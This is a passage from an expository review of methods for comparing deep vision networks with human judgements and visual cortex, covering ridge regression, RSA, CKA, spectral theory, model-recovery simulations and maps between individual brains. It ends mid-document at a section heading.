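All nine of those networks were convolutional and had learned the same task from nearly the same photographs. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) tested a much wider range of networks, 224 in all, using the Natural Scenes Dataset. The study ran more than 1.8 billion regressions and 50,300 representational similarity analyses. Many of its comparisons were controlled, meaning the networks differed in only one property.

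Architecture had little effect on how well networks predicted brain responses. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, did about as well as transformers, which can combine information from distant parts of the image from the first layer. The training objective also made little difference. Networks that learned only from images did nearly as well as networks that learned to match images with text. The training images had the largest and most consistent effect, as they did for similarity judgements.

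*What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models* (2021), an earlier and smaller study, compared 72 networks across 16 visual regions. It also found that architecture hardly mattered, but in this study the training task had a clear effect. Networks trained on classification or self-supervised learning predicted brain responses better than networks trained on other tasks. The two studies need not conflict, because the later one compared objectives that both produce good general-purpose features. In the earlier study, Conwell and colleagues also found that reweighting the features improved prediction substantially and that the weights worked equally well on thousands of new images. This rules out overfitting, but not hidden differences like the one between networks A and B.

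In 2024 Conwell and colleagues found that many networks predicted the brain equally well, even though their underlying representations clearly differed. They concluded that the standard methods for linking networks to brains "may be too flexible".

Another explanation is that the networks share the features that predict visual cortex. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. The dimensions that recurred across networks were also the most similar to human fMRI responses. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its representational similarity to the brain. Flexible regression is unlikely to explain this, because the universal dimensions were identified from the networks alone, without brain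 data. On this account, the similar scores reflect a real resemblance limited to a small set of shared dimensions, and the networks may still organise everything else differently.

Both explanations probably contribute, and comparing networks with the brain without fitting a map does not settle the question. *Contrastive learning to fine-tune feature extraction models for the visual cortex* (2026) compares AlexNet and a large CLIP transformer in this way. AlexNet matched the brain better when the distance between images was based on correlation, but CLIP did slightly better with Euclidean distance. The choice of images can matter as much as the choice of method. In *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* (2026), the largest gap between AlexNet and a vision transformer was 10% of explained variance on ordinary photographs and 25% on synthetic images.

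### Equal scores from different hierarchies

Networks with similar scores can also differ in which layers best predict which visual areas. *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (Yang, 2024) mapped the features that best predict each voxel. In CLIP, the order of the intermediate layers matched the order of the visual areas. In networks trained to classify or segment images, the layers unexpectedly departed from this order, even when the architecture and overall score were similar.

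Networks trained directly on brain data are a clearer example. Researchers used the Natural Scenes Dataset to train networks from scratch to predict responses in V1, V2, V3 and V4, which textbooks usually describe as successive stages of processing. One network, trained to predict all four areas together, outperformed AlexNet in 80% of voxels on average. It also showed the familiar hierarchy, with the lower half of its layers uniquely contributing roughly 60% of the prediction for V1 but 30% for V4.

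They then trained four separate networks of the same design, one for each area. The lower half of the V4 network uniquely supplied more than 90% of its prediction, compared with roughly 75% for the other areas. If V4 needed a long sequence of processing steps, its network should have relied on its upper layers. The separate networks were still as accurate as the joint one in V1 to V3, and somewhat better in V4, where the separate network was more accurate in 68% of voxels.

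Two models therefore predict V4 about equally well, one that draws on deep layers and one that barely uses them. The separate V4 network also did not need to compute V1's representation as an intermediate step. A good prediction from a hierarchical network is thus weak evidence that the brain has a hierarchy. The brain may still have one, and there is anatomical evidence for it too. Both models are also incomplete, since the best networks captured between 37% and 78% of the explainable variance, depending on the person and the area. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* (2026) extends the approach to four higher regions, including one known for its response to faces.

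### How the spectrum and the alignment combine in one score

A mathematical account of ridge regression explains how such different networks can tie. It starts from the fact that a representation has more variance in some directions than in others. The variance along each principal component is its eigenvalue, λ_i, and the full list of eigenvalues is the spectrum. (The subscript distinguishes them from the ridge penalty, which earlier formulas called λ and which is α from here on.) A common summary of the spectrum is the effective dimensionality,

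(Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i².

With eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1, this is 6² / 18 = 2. The representation varies along three directions, but one is so dominant that they count as only two. Three equal eigenvalues would give 3.

*A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (Canatar, Feather and colleagues, 2023) applies this theory to predicting neural responses. The calculation begins with XXᵀ, the table of inner products between the network's feature vectors for every pair of images. Its eigenvectors v_i are patterns across the images, such as high values for animals and low values for furniture, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly that pattern appears in the network's features.

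The next quantity is the alignment between the network and the brain. If Y is the table of brain responses, then

a_i = ‖Yᵀv_i‖² / ‖Y‖²

is the share of the response variance that lies along pattern i. These shares add up to 1. They depend on the directions of the network's patterns but not on their strength.

Regression on p training images learns some patterns better than others. The fraction of pattern i that remains unpredicted is

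E_i = κ² / [(1 − γ)(pλ_i + κ)²].

Here κ acts as an effective penalty. It is larger than α because a limited number of images cannot determine all the directions. It satisfies κ = α + κ Σ λ_i / (pλ_i + κ), which is usually solved numerically. The term γ = Σ pλ_i² / (pλ_i + κ)² raises the error of all patterns by the same factor. With no training images (p = 0), every E_i is 1 and the regression predicts nothing. As p grows, E_i falls fastest for the patterns with large eigenvalues. The total error is the sum of a_i E_i over all patterns.

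Two networks can have the same total variance and the same three patterns but different eigenvalues, such as 4, 1 and 1 for the first and 2, 2 and 2 for the second. With four training images and α = 2.2, the first network leaves 0.06 of its strong pattern and 0.35 of each weak pattern unpredicted, while the second leaves 0.18 of each pattern unpredicted. The total error depends on how much of the brain's variance lies in each pattern.

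| Response variance along the first pattern | Error with eigenvalues 4, 1, 1 | Error with eigenvalues 2, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 58% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 80% | 0.11 | 0.18 |

(The theory is accurate only for large samples. The errors stay the same if 100 patterns, each with a hundredth of the eigenvalue, replace every pattern and there are 400 training images.)

In the middle row, the networks have the same score but make different errors. The weak patterns account for 0.15 of the first network's total error of 0.18, while the first pattern accounts for more than half of the second network's error. A single score doesn't show this difference or the difference in geometry. One network has four times as much variance in the first pattern as in the others, while the other network has equal variance in all three.

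The formula uses the network's features only through the inner products in XXᵀ, so two networks with the same inner products must get the same ridge score. The table shows that networks with different inner products can also get the same score. More data would not separate the two networks in the table, because with unlimited noiseless data, regression learns every pattern whose eigenvalue is above zero, and both errors would fall to zero.

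### What the theory finds in real networks

Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on 516 layers from 32 networks, using recordings from neurons in monkeys. The recordings captured responses to 135 textures in V1 and V2 and to 3,200 images of objects in V4 and IT. The formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the measured errors for V4 and IT and about 90% for V1 and V2.

The spectrum and the alignment enter the formula separately, so Canatar and colleagues could swap them between a trained and an untrained ResNet-50. The error for IT was low whenever they used the trained network's alignment, even with the untrained network's spectrum. Training also changed the spectrum, but this had little effect on the score. The trained network predicts IT better because its patterns across images are more like the brain's. This is evidence that a fitted score reflects more than the flexibility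 of the linear map, at least when the comparison is with random features.

In a comparison of early and late layers, the spectrum of the early layers reduced the prediction error in V1, and alignment made little difference. In IT, the improvement came from the alignment of the late layers. So no single property makes a network predict well in every area.

Canatar and colleagues describe how the error is distributed by splitting it into a radius and a dimension, with the error equal to the radius times the square root of the dimension. A high dimension means that many patterns contribute to the error, and a large radius at the same total error means that a few patterns dominate it. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny image changes designed to fool it, hardly changed the total error of a ResNet-50 in V2, V4 and IT. But it lowered the dimension and raised the radius,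 so fewer patterns accounted for about the same error.

The theory allows many combinations of radius and dimension at each level of error. Canatar and colleagues found far fewer among real networks than they had expected, and they found no clear differences between networks trained with and without labels. Some networks may therefore predict visual cortex equally well because they are similar, as Chen and Bonner's universal dimensions would suggest.

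Which network predicts visual cortex best can depend on how many images are used to fit the linear map. With few images, a network does well if its strongest patterns match the brain, because regression learns those first. With more images, the weaker patterns also affect the prediction error. In one ResNet-18, a late layer had the lowest error for IT at small sample sizes and the highest at large ones.

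The theory ignores the noise in brain responses. Canatar and colleagues also used the same tiny ridge penalty for all networks, whereas many studies tune it for each network or voxel. Tuning could remove some of the differences that a spectrum causes. Even so, their scores correlated strongly with those of Brain-Score, a public benchmark that uses another kind of regression, when both used the same measure of accuracy.

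### The dispute over dimensionality

In 2022 Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner reported that networks with a higher effective dimensionality predict visual cortex better. If so, very different networks could get similar scores because they have similar effective dimensionality, even if their features represent different things. A network might then fit the brain well mainly because it gives the linear map many usable directions, rather than because its features resemble the brain's.

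However, Canatar and colleagues found no strong correlation between effective dimensionality and the error in any of the four areas when they used all of a layer's activations. The toy networks show how this can happen, since the one with the higher dimensionality does better in the first row of the table and worse in the last.

The disagreement seems to come from how the two groups prepared the features. Elmoznino and Bonner reduced the activations before the regression, either by averaging each filter over the whole image or by keeping only some principal components. When Canatar and colleagues averaged in the same way, they found a fairly strong relationship in IT. But averaging also made the predictions worse overall, because it discards useful variation, including where in the image a feature occurs. A plausible explanation is that dimensionality matters when there are few usable directions,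 as there are after averaging, whereas in a full layer, which can have a million activations, it matters more whether the directions are relevant to the neural responses.

In two other studies, a few dimensions seemed to be enough when the comparison used similarities between images, which depend mostly on the strongest directions. Chen and Bonner needed fewer than ten dimensions per network, and in the one network that Storrs and colleagues examined in detail, the match with IT stopped improving at about 50 components. A regression onto single neurons or voxels can also use weak directions if there is enough data. The plateau at 50 may also be partly due to the small experiment, because 62 images cannot reveal very many separate dimensions.

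### Counting the units that a prediction needs

Limiting how many units the regression may use can separate networks that otherwise score alike. Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026) tried this in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, using recordings from 102 neurons in V1, 103 in V2 and 211 in V4 of macaque monkeys. For each neuron, they selected between 5 and 1,000 units with the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets most weights to zero. They then used ridge regression to fit new weights for only those units.

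The deep networks compared all had the AlexNet architecture but differed in training. With no limit on the number of units used, the network trained on ImageNet labels predicted V1 responses only modestly better than one with random weights. The advantage was much clearer when each neuron was predicted from a handful of units, and the random network narrowed the gap only when it could use hundreds. A random network has a huge number of arbitrary features, and a large enough combination of them can approximate many responses. The trained network needs fewer units because some of them already respond rather like the neurons.

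In V2, the networks differed mainly in how much their few best units could predict. Adding more units improved all the networks' predictions at about the same rate. Yerxa and colleagues also divided the scores by type of image, for example into natural-looking textures and noise with the same overall frequency content. This was less informative about the differences between networks, because most of them predicted responses well or poorly for the same images.

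Two networks can score the same on ridge regression and RSA but differ in how many units they need to predict a neuron. Suppose that one network has a unit for animals, with activation a, and a unit for indoor scenes, with activation b. Another has two units with activations (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The second network is a rotation of the first, so the distances between images and the ridge predictions are the same. But predicting a neuron that responds only to animals takes one unit from the first network and two from the second. Whether this should count against the second network depends on what it is meant to model. It is reasonable to expect individual units to match individual cells when modeling single neurons. This is harder to justify for fMRI, where each voxel pools the activity of many neurons.

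## Simulations in which the right network is known

When several networks predict human choices or visual cortex about equally well after fitting, they may resemble people to the same degree, or the fitted maps may have hidden their differences. Real data cannot show which is true, because nobody knows in advance which network should score highest. Researchers therefore run the usual comparison on simulated data, using one network's responses in place of those from human participants or the brain. If the comparison works, that network should get the highest score.

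Cognitive modellers call this test "model recovery". Its main result is a recovery rate, the share of simulated experiments in which the comparison picks the right model. The rate is like statistical power, extended to more than two hypotheses. Guessing among 20 candidate models gives a rate of 5%.

### Matching layers across training runs

An early test used no human data. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) trained ten copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. The copies had the same layers but started from different random weights. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy, which should be the layer in the same position. The test excluded the output layer, leaving nine layers to choose from, so guessing would be right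 about 11% of the time.

| Measure of similarity | What it fits | Correct layer found |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation (mean) | Linear maps on both layers | 1.4% |
| Canonical correlation (mean square) | Linear maps on both layers | 10.6% |
| Linear regression | A linear map on one layer | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | Nothing | 99.3% |

Canonical correlation analysis looks for weighted sums of each layer's features that correlate as strongly as possible across the two layers. CKA, or centred kernel alignment, is a close relative of representational similarity analysis. If X and Y hold the activations of the two layers, with each feature's mean subtracted, then

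CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

CKA equals the cosine of the angle between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, the two tables of inner products between the images' feature vectors. Rotating the features or scaling them all by the same factor leaves CKA unchanged, but strengthening one feature relative to another changes it.

Kornblith and colleagues also proved that some measures fail when a layer has at least as many units as there are images. If the images' activation patterns are linearly independent, an invertible matrix can turn any such representation into any other, so a measure that is unaffected by invertible matrices gives them all the same score.

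Avitan and Golan point out that overfitting could be a simpler explanation for the low scores in the table, because the researchers fitted and scored the regressions on the same images. The first layers of these networks have 16,384 activations per image, and the training set has 50,000 images. A regression with that many random predictors would explain about a third of the variance by chance, so a wide layer can look similar to almost anything. This could also be why one version of canonical correlation did worse than guessing.

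Results from another kind of network support this explanation. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on Transformers trained to translate English into German. All 12 sublayers had the same width, and the data covered 75,804 words and word fragments. Every measure now did much better than guessing. The researchers recorded activations at four points in each sublayer, and at three of them the mean-square version of canonical correlation was right more often than linear CKA. So flexible measures can work when the layers are equally wide and data are plentiful.

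The measures are also special cases of canonical correlation with an added penalty, if the result is suitably normalised. No penalty gives ordinary canonical correlation, a very strong penalty on both layers gives CKA, and a strong penalty on only one layer gives linear regression. Kornblith and colleagues decided against intermediate penalties. They acknowledge that a well-chosen penalty improves predictions on new data, but argue that it makes the meaning of "similarity" more ambiguous.

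### Identifying an architecture from noiseless activations

In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested their regressions on held-out images, which avoids the problem of overfitting to the scored images. They first used 15 networks to predict recordings from macaque monkeys. The networks had similar scores, with a standard deviation of only about 0.02 in V2, V4 and IT. To find out whether the method could distinguish such networks, they then replaced the recordings with the activations of a known network.

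Each of six architectures served in turn as this target. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional. CORnet-S has recurrent connections, which feed activity back into earlier steps. The other two are a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. The candidates were the same six architectures, trained on the same images. In all but one case, the matching candidate had started from different random weights, so it shared the target's architecture but was not an exact copy.

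The researchers sampled 3,000 units from each target layer, far more than the few hundred neurons in a typical experiment. For each layer of each candidate, they fitted ridge regressions to predict each target unit's responses to 3,200 pictures of synthetic objects. They used one round of cross-validation to choose the penalty and another to measure the correlation between predicted and actual responses to images left out of the fit. A candidate layer's score was the median correlation across the target units, and the researchers compared candidates by their highest-scoring layers.

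The right architecture gave the best predictions for most target layers, but not for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. In one case, CORnet-S best predicted activations that came from ResNet18. A neuroscientist with that result would infer that the system has recurrent connections, which ResNet18 lacks. CKA gave the right architecture the highest score for every target, although some other architectures scored nearly as high.

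The difficulty arises partly because two training runs of the same architecture produce different features. AlexNet predicted the macaque recordings about as well as it predicted a separately trained AlexNet, or slightly better. A network with exactly the right architecture can therefore still get a modest score.

Han and colleagues also tested whether regression and CKA could be used to tell if the target was a convolutional network or a transformer. They compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers, leaving the target's exact architecture out of both groups. The targets were VGG13, ResNet34 and a large vision transformer. The two groups did not differ significantly for ten of the target layers with regression and for 15 with CKA. So CKA, which involves no fitting, was better for finding the exact architecture when it was available, but somewhat worse for finding the right family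 when it was not.

The choice of images mattered too. Han and colleagues measured how far the right architecture stood out with an index,

(score of the right architecture − mean score of the others) / (score of the right architecture + mean score of the others).

Scores of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, give an index of 0.09. The index was higher for synthetic objects and photographs than for textures and noise, even in early layers, which neuroscientists often study with such patterns. Photographs from the web worked as well as the ImageNet pictures on which the networks had trained, and often better. However, the texture set had only 135 images while the others had at least 3,000, which may explain part of the lower index for textures.

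### Simulating noisy human choices

The targets in both studies responded without the noise that hides small differences between networks in human choices. Avitan and Golan therefore simulated the odd-one-out task with realistic variability:

1. They fitted a full matrix W for each of 20 networks to about 4.5 million human choices from THINGS.
2. They adjusted the temperature of each fitted network until its choices were as variable as people's.
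3. They picked one of these networks to play the participants and drew its answers to new random triplets, one answer per triplet.
4. They discarded the fitted matrices and refitted all 20 networks from scratch to the simulated answers, including the network that had produced them.
5. They tested all 20 on triplets of new images and recorded which one predicted the answers best.

The researchers used 18 amounts of training data, from 50 triplets to 4.2 million. For each amount, they ran 600 simulations, with every network standing in for the participants in 30 of them, each with different random triplets.

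For the second step, Avitan and Golan returned to the triplets used to estimate the human noise ceiling. They chose the temperature at which the probability of the network's most likely answer averaged 67.8% across these triplets, matching the ceiling. Ordinary calibration makes an inaccurate model's predictions less certain, but this procedure gives accurate and inaccurate networks the same overall variability, so no network gets an easier test from less noisy simulated data. Because the procedure matches only the average, the triplets that produce uncertain predictions could still differ from those on which people are unsure.

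Every fit uses the penalty that pulls W towards a multiple of the identity. Written out, it is

R(W) = min over γ of ‖W − γI‖² = ‖W‖² − (tr W)² / p.

Here ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W, tr W is the sum of its diagonal entries, and p is the number of features. The second form comes from expanding the square into ‖W‖² − 2γ tr W + γ²p, which is smallest when γ = tr W / p, the average diagonal entry. For diag(0.5, 2), the map that repairs the toy network A, γ is 1.25. Because γ is free, scaling all the features by the same factor incurs no penalty, while changing their relative strength or mixing them does.

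Avitan and Golan report that this penalty predicts real choices about as well as one that pulls W towards zero, when each is set to its best strength. Their statistical test treated average accuracies as equivalent if they differed by less than five percentage points. This margin is wide, because fitted scores on the real choices often differ by much less.

### How often the right network wins

| Training triplets | Candidates | Right network wins | Guessing |
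|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 20 | Below 20% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 20 | Below 50% | 5% |
| 4.2 million | 20 | Below 80% | 5% |
| 4.2 million | 30 | About 70% | 3% |

An experiment with 100,000 trials, which is large for psychology, would lead researchers to pick the wrong network more often than the right one. More data helps, but accuracy levels off below 80%. The ten extra networks in the last row, most of them trained on images and captions, made the task harder, as expected.

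The networks have between 512 and 4,096 features, so their matrices have between about 260,000 and 17 million entries. A larger matrix might fit any data better. To test this, Avitan and Golan reduced every network to its first 500 principal components, giving each a 500-by-500 matrix, but recovery did not improve.

In the simulations with 30 networks, the winner had the same type of training objective as the right network (labels, images alone, or images with text) in 73.7% of cases, and the same type of architecture (convolutional or transformer) in 70.3%.

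These figures are worse than they look, because the group is automatically right whenever the right network wins. The group figures therefore cannot fall below the recovery rate for individual networks, which was about 70%. When a wrong network won, it must usually have come from a different group, so the errors were not just confusions between closely related networks.

### Networks that win on other networks' data

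OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50 repeatedly ranked first on data that other networks had produced. Removing it would not have solved the problem, because four of the 20 networks had an average rank worse than second on their own data, so more than one other network typically ranked above them.

This bias affects how strongly a win suggests that a network is the right one. The recovery rate is the probability that a network wins if it is the right one, but a researcher with a winner needs the probability that it is the right one given that it won. Suppose that 20 networks are equally plausible, and that one of them always wins on its own data but also wins 10% of the time on data from each of the other 19. If it wins, the probability that it is the right one is 1 / (1 + 1.9), or 34%. These numbers are invented, but the problem is more than hypothetical, because CLIP ResNet-50 had the highest fitted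 score on the real human choices. A win by a network that rarely wins on other networks' data would be much stronger evidence.

To find out which properties go with such errors, Avitan and Golan took each pair of a generating network and a rival and subtracted the rival's accuracy from the generating network's, so a negative difference means the rival was more accurate. With the largest amount of data, this gave 11,400 differences. They then regressed these differences on five properties of each network: its number of features, its total number of parameters, its effective dimensionality before and after fitting, and its shift (how much fitting to human choices had changed its geometry). Three of the ten coefficients were significant.

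| Property | Standardised coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of the rival | 0.495 | 0.286 to 0.841 |
| Shift of the generating network | −0.228 | −0.442 to −0.117 |
| Effective dimensionality of the generating network after fitting | −0.455 | −0.840 to −0.175 |

A network that needed a large shift to match people is therefore at a disadvantage in predicting both other networks' simulated data and its own. CLIP ResNet-50 had the smallest shift of the 20 networks, 0.17, and the lowest effective dimensionality after fitting, 16. EfficientNet-B7, NASNet Large and Inception-ResNet-v2, which often predicted their own data less well than another network did, had shifts between 0.52 and 0.62.

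The evidence about shift is stronger than the evidence about dimensionality. Avitan and Golan repeated the analysis with intrinsic dimensionality, which uses the distances between neighbouring images to estimate how many coordinates the representation needs. This measure had no significant effect, but both shifts still did. The regression cannot show that a large shift causes the errors, because it includes only 20 networks and their properties tend to be correlated.

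### How the right network can lose

The network that produced the data can still lose to another network when it is refitted. If the refit recovered the matrix behind the simulated choices, no other network could predict them better, but it has to estimate that matrix from limited data. Avitan and Golan do not test where this estimation fails, so the explanation below is based on the design of their simulations.

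Millions of triplets can still come from few images. Each fit sets aside a third of the 1,854 images for testing and a fifth of the remainder for choosing λ, which leaves about 989 for training. These form 488,566 pairs, so each pair appears about 26 times in 4.2 million triplets. Additional triplets make the estimates of the same similarities more precise but add no new images.

For a network with 1,024 features, the matrix W has more than a million entries. The similarities depend on W only through the symmetric matrix WWᵀ, which has 524,800 separate values to fit, still more than the number of pairs. The 989 images can also cover at most 989 of the 1,024 directions in which the features can vary. The training choices do not constrain W in the remaining directions, so the penalty alone determines the fit there and keeps the network's original weighting, up to an overall scale. The penalty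 also has a strong influence in directions along which the training images vary only a little.

New images can vary in all of these directions, so the refitted network's geometry on them reflects both the simulated choices and the original features. How well it matches the generating network depends on its original geometry. All 20 generating networks had been fitted to the same human choices, which had made their geometries much more alike. A network that was already close to the human geometry can therefore predict any of them with a small change to W, while one that started far away needs a large change, which must be estimated from about half the images.

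The toy networks show how this can reverse the result. Suppose network A, fitted with the map diag(0.5, 2), produces the choices. Among cat, dog and sofa, it picks the sofa as the odd one out with probability 0.94. Suppose A is then refitted to a small sample of its own choices, and the penalty holds the map halfway between 1.25 times the identity and the right map, at diag(0.875, 1.625). The similarity of cat and dog is then 2.64 and that of cat and sofa 3.06, so A now picks the dog as the odd one out with probability 0.59. Network B's original features already give the right similarities, so it picks the sofa without any fitting and predicts A's choices better than the refitted A does.

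This explanation fits the bias towards CLIP ResNet-50, the effect of the shifts and the flattening of the recovery curve. But uncovered directions can't be the whole problem, because recovery was no better in the simulations with 500 components, where WWᵀ has only 125,250 separate values and 989 images can cover every direction. Noise is a likely second cause, since each choice carries little information and the penalty still limits changes that the data support only weakly. This might also explain why high effective dimensionality is a disadvantage, as it leaves more directions to estimate.

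A direct test would keep the number of triplets fixed and draw them from many more photographs. This is easy in a simulation, because a network can generate responses to any image. If the shortage of images is the main problem, recovery should rise well above 80%.

The explanation also makes the errors less arbitrary. If CLIP ResNet-50 scores highest because its original geometry is close to the human one, its score does reflect a resemblance to people, but only indirectly, through a penalty that researchers usually set to maximise prediction accuracy.

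### The trade-off between accuracy and recovery

Avitan and Golan repeated the simulations with less flexible maps: the identity, a diagonal matrix and a thin rectangular one. In each case, the generating network and the candidates used the same kind of map. The more flexible the map, the better the networks predicted real human choices on average, and the less often the simulations recovered the right network.

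If the full matrix makes recovery worse than thirty columns do, there is no gain in accuracy to compensate, because thirty columns predict the real choices just as well. Choosing between unfitted and fitted features is harder, because fitting improves accuracy a good deal.

High recovery without fitting is partly a result of the simulations' design. The generating network's predictions come from the same probabilities that produced the data. No other network can predict better on average, so with enough test trials the generating network scores highest unless another makes the same predictions. Real participants' representations don't exactly match the geometry of any candidate network, so the simulations don't show how an unfitted comparison would perform if people used a network's features with different weights.

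The toy networks suggest that an unfitted comparison could perform badly. If people used A's features with weights of 0.5 and 2, B would score higher. That result is correct if the researcher wants to know which network's original geometry is closest to people's, but not if the aim is to find the network whose features people reweight. A fitted comparison would not help, because it cannot distinguish A from B.

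Avitan and Golan conclude that choosing a method only for its predictive accuracy tends to yield one that identifies models poorly. They recommend running recovery simulations alongside the real comparison. They also suggest more diagnostic images, and maps constrained by biology or by how individuals differ. Researchers who work on maps between individual brains dispute that better prediction has to make identification worse.

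### How much carries over to real comparisons

Fitted scores recover the right network close to 80% of the time, far above the 5% expected from guessing, so they are informative. Sixteen of the 20 networks ranked second or better, on average, on data simulated from them. A short list of the top few networks would therefore be more trustworthy than the top-scoring network alone.

The recovery rate also counts an error whenever the right network loses, however narrowly. In a real study, a careful researcher might report a narrow loss as a tie. The narrow losses are unlikely to be due to chance in the test set, which had about 525,000 triplets in the largest simulations and a sampling error below 0.1 percentage points. They probably reflect differences in how well the networks learned from the training data.

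All of these rates come from one task and one set of networks. Avitan and Golan warn that they cannot tell how severe the problem is for brain data, where each image produces many continuous responses instead of a single choice. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from simulated responses, though it uses simple numerical features instead of deep networks. It compares two models, one with 20 features that generated the responses and another that shares most of those features, so guessing would pick the right one half the time.

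In one set of simulations, each of 200 stimuli produced a single noisy response, which was a weighted sum of ten of the features. The rival model lacked five of these ten. Regression picked the right model 94.2% of the time, compared with 91.6% or 85.3% for unfitted RSA, depending on the type of correlation. When Gao and colleagues made the ten irrelevant features correlate more strongly with one another, regression hardly changed, but the better version of RSA fell to 76.1%. An unfitted comparison gives weight to every feature, including those that don't affect the response.

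In other simulations, where the response depended nonlinearly on the distances between stimuli, RSA did better than regression, but only with correlation distance. It identified the right model 99.0% of the time, compared with 95.9% for regression. With Euclidean distance, RSA's accuracy was 83.4%.

Gao and colleagues also simulated 121 voxels and fitted ridge regressions from the features to the voxels before comparing geometries. Fitting improved the match on new stimuli for both the right model and its rival, but it did not consistently make the right one easier to identify. The simulations show that fitting does not always harm identification. However, they had at least 100 stimuli for 20 features, whereas real networks often have more features than there are images, so they provide little evidence about how fitting works with thousands of features.

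Every study of this kind is limited because, with real people, no candidate network is exactly right, and a comparison can at most find the one that resembles them most. In Avitan and Golan's simulations, the right network was always among the candidates, with exactly the same features. Han and colleagues made the test harder by using a different training run of the same architecture. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, likewise reserved a separate training run of each network for their recovery tests. Han and colleagues' comparison of convolutional networks with transformers comes closest to the situation with real people, because the target's own architecture was missing from the candidates. In that comparison, neither regression nor CKA reliably separated the two families.

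## Using maps between individual brains as the standard of flexibility

The simulations show that flexible maps have a drawback, but not how much flexibility a comparison should allow. One principled answer is to allow only as much as it takes to match two human brains. Neurons in one person's visual cortex generally have no exact counterparts in another's, so even a comparison between two people needs a map. If that map has to be linear, a network should also be allowed a linear map, but nothing more flexible.

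### The argument from individual differences

Cao and Yamins (2021) make this argument in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, as part of an account of how models explain. They start from Kaplan and Craver's (2011) condition that a model explains a phenomenon when its variables correspond to parts and activities of the underlying mechanism, and the dependencies among the variables correspond to causal relations among those parts. Skeptics think deep networks obviously fail this condition, since their units don't spike and their training method is biologically implausible.

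Cao and Yamins reply that neuroscientists also ignore most biological detail, for example when they reduce a neuron's activity to an average firing rate. They keep the condition but add two requirements. The model must run, taking in new images and producing the behaviour of interest, and researchers must map it to a brain by the same principles they would use to map one individual's brain to another's.

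The second requirement reflects the fact that there is no single primate visual system, only a population of individuals. On this view, "V4" or "IT" refers to what those individuals have in common once suitable maps have removed their differences. If linear maps are enough, the response of neuron i in one animal to image x is

n_i(x) = Σ a_ji m_j(x),

where m_j(x) is the response of neuron j in the same area of another animal and the weights a_ji are the same for all images. If a network layer takes the place of the second animal, this is the regression that researchers already use. A weighted sum of units may not look much like a mechanism, but two monkeys correspond to each other in the same sense.

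Cao and Yamins give several reasons for choosing linear maps. One-to-one matching is probably too strict for V4 and IT, where each neuron's preferences depend on experience. A linear map also cannot reproduce the nonlinear steps between successive areas, so it doesn't make V4 and IT look the same. In recordings, linear maps match the same area across two animals much better than they match two areas within one animal. An invertible linear map also preserves whatever a linear readout can extract, so two animals whose areas are related by such a map should perform equally well on any task that relies on that area.

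That last reason holds only under ideal conditions. An invertible map connects the toy networks A and B, but if their units were noisy, the animal feature would be easier to read out from B, where it is stronger.

Cao and Yamins call linear maps a first pass, since no experiment had yet recorded enough neurons to test whether they are right. They also point to signs that linear maps are too flexible. Every monkey's V1 contains neurons that detect edges, but a linear map can turn a set of edge detectors into units that don't detect edges. Certain parts of every monkey's IT also have a large share of neurons that respond to faces, and a linear map can change that share.

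### A pass mark for brain-like models

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, use the differences between brains to set a pass mark. Alan Turing's original test asks whether people can tell a machine's behaviour from a human's. The NeuroAI version adds the requirement that the machine's internal representations differ from a brain's by no more than brains differ from each other. It works as follows:

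1. The researcher chooses a measure of distance between two sets of responses, which may include a fitted map, and corrects it for noise.
2. This gives one set of distances between every pair of individuals, and another between the model and each individual.
3. A statistical test compares the two sets. The model passes if the test finds no significant difference and the model's distances are not systematically larger.

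Feather and colleagues estimate that the best networks reach about 90% of the similarity between individuals on common benchmarks for macaque IT, human fMRI and mouse visual cortex. In monkey dorsomedial frontal cortex, networks are far below the similarity between individuals. Papers often report that similarity only in a supplement and emphasise how far networks fall below a higher ceiling, which is based on repeated measurements of the same individual. Feather and colleagues conclude that the field has nearly exhausted some of its standard benchmarks and needs harder ones.

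This test cannot rank networks that predict a brain as well as other brains do. In the study by Storrs and colleagues, three of the nine networks already predicted IT about as well as other people's data did, so the test would give no reason to prefer one of them. The user also chooses the distance, so the test leaves open how flexible the map should be. Feather and colleagues recommend the strictest map that suits the scientific question. A looser map makes both the network and other brains look more similar to a given brain, so a network could pass with one map and fail with another.

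Failing to find a difference is also weak evidence that there is none. A study with two monkeys has at most two distances between the monkeys, one in each direction, and two between the network and the monkeys. Even if both of the network's distances were larger than both distances between the monkeys, a two-sided rank test would give a p-value of 1/3, far from significant. Only the requirement that the network's distances not be systematically larger could then stop a poor network from passing. An equivalence test would instead require evidence that the difference is smaller than a margin set in advance.

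### Looking for the strictest map that works

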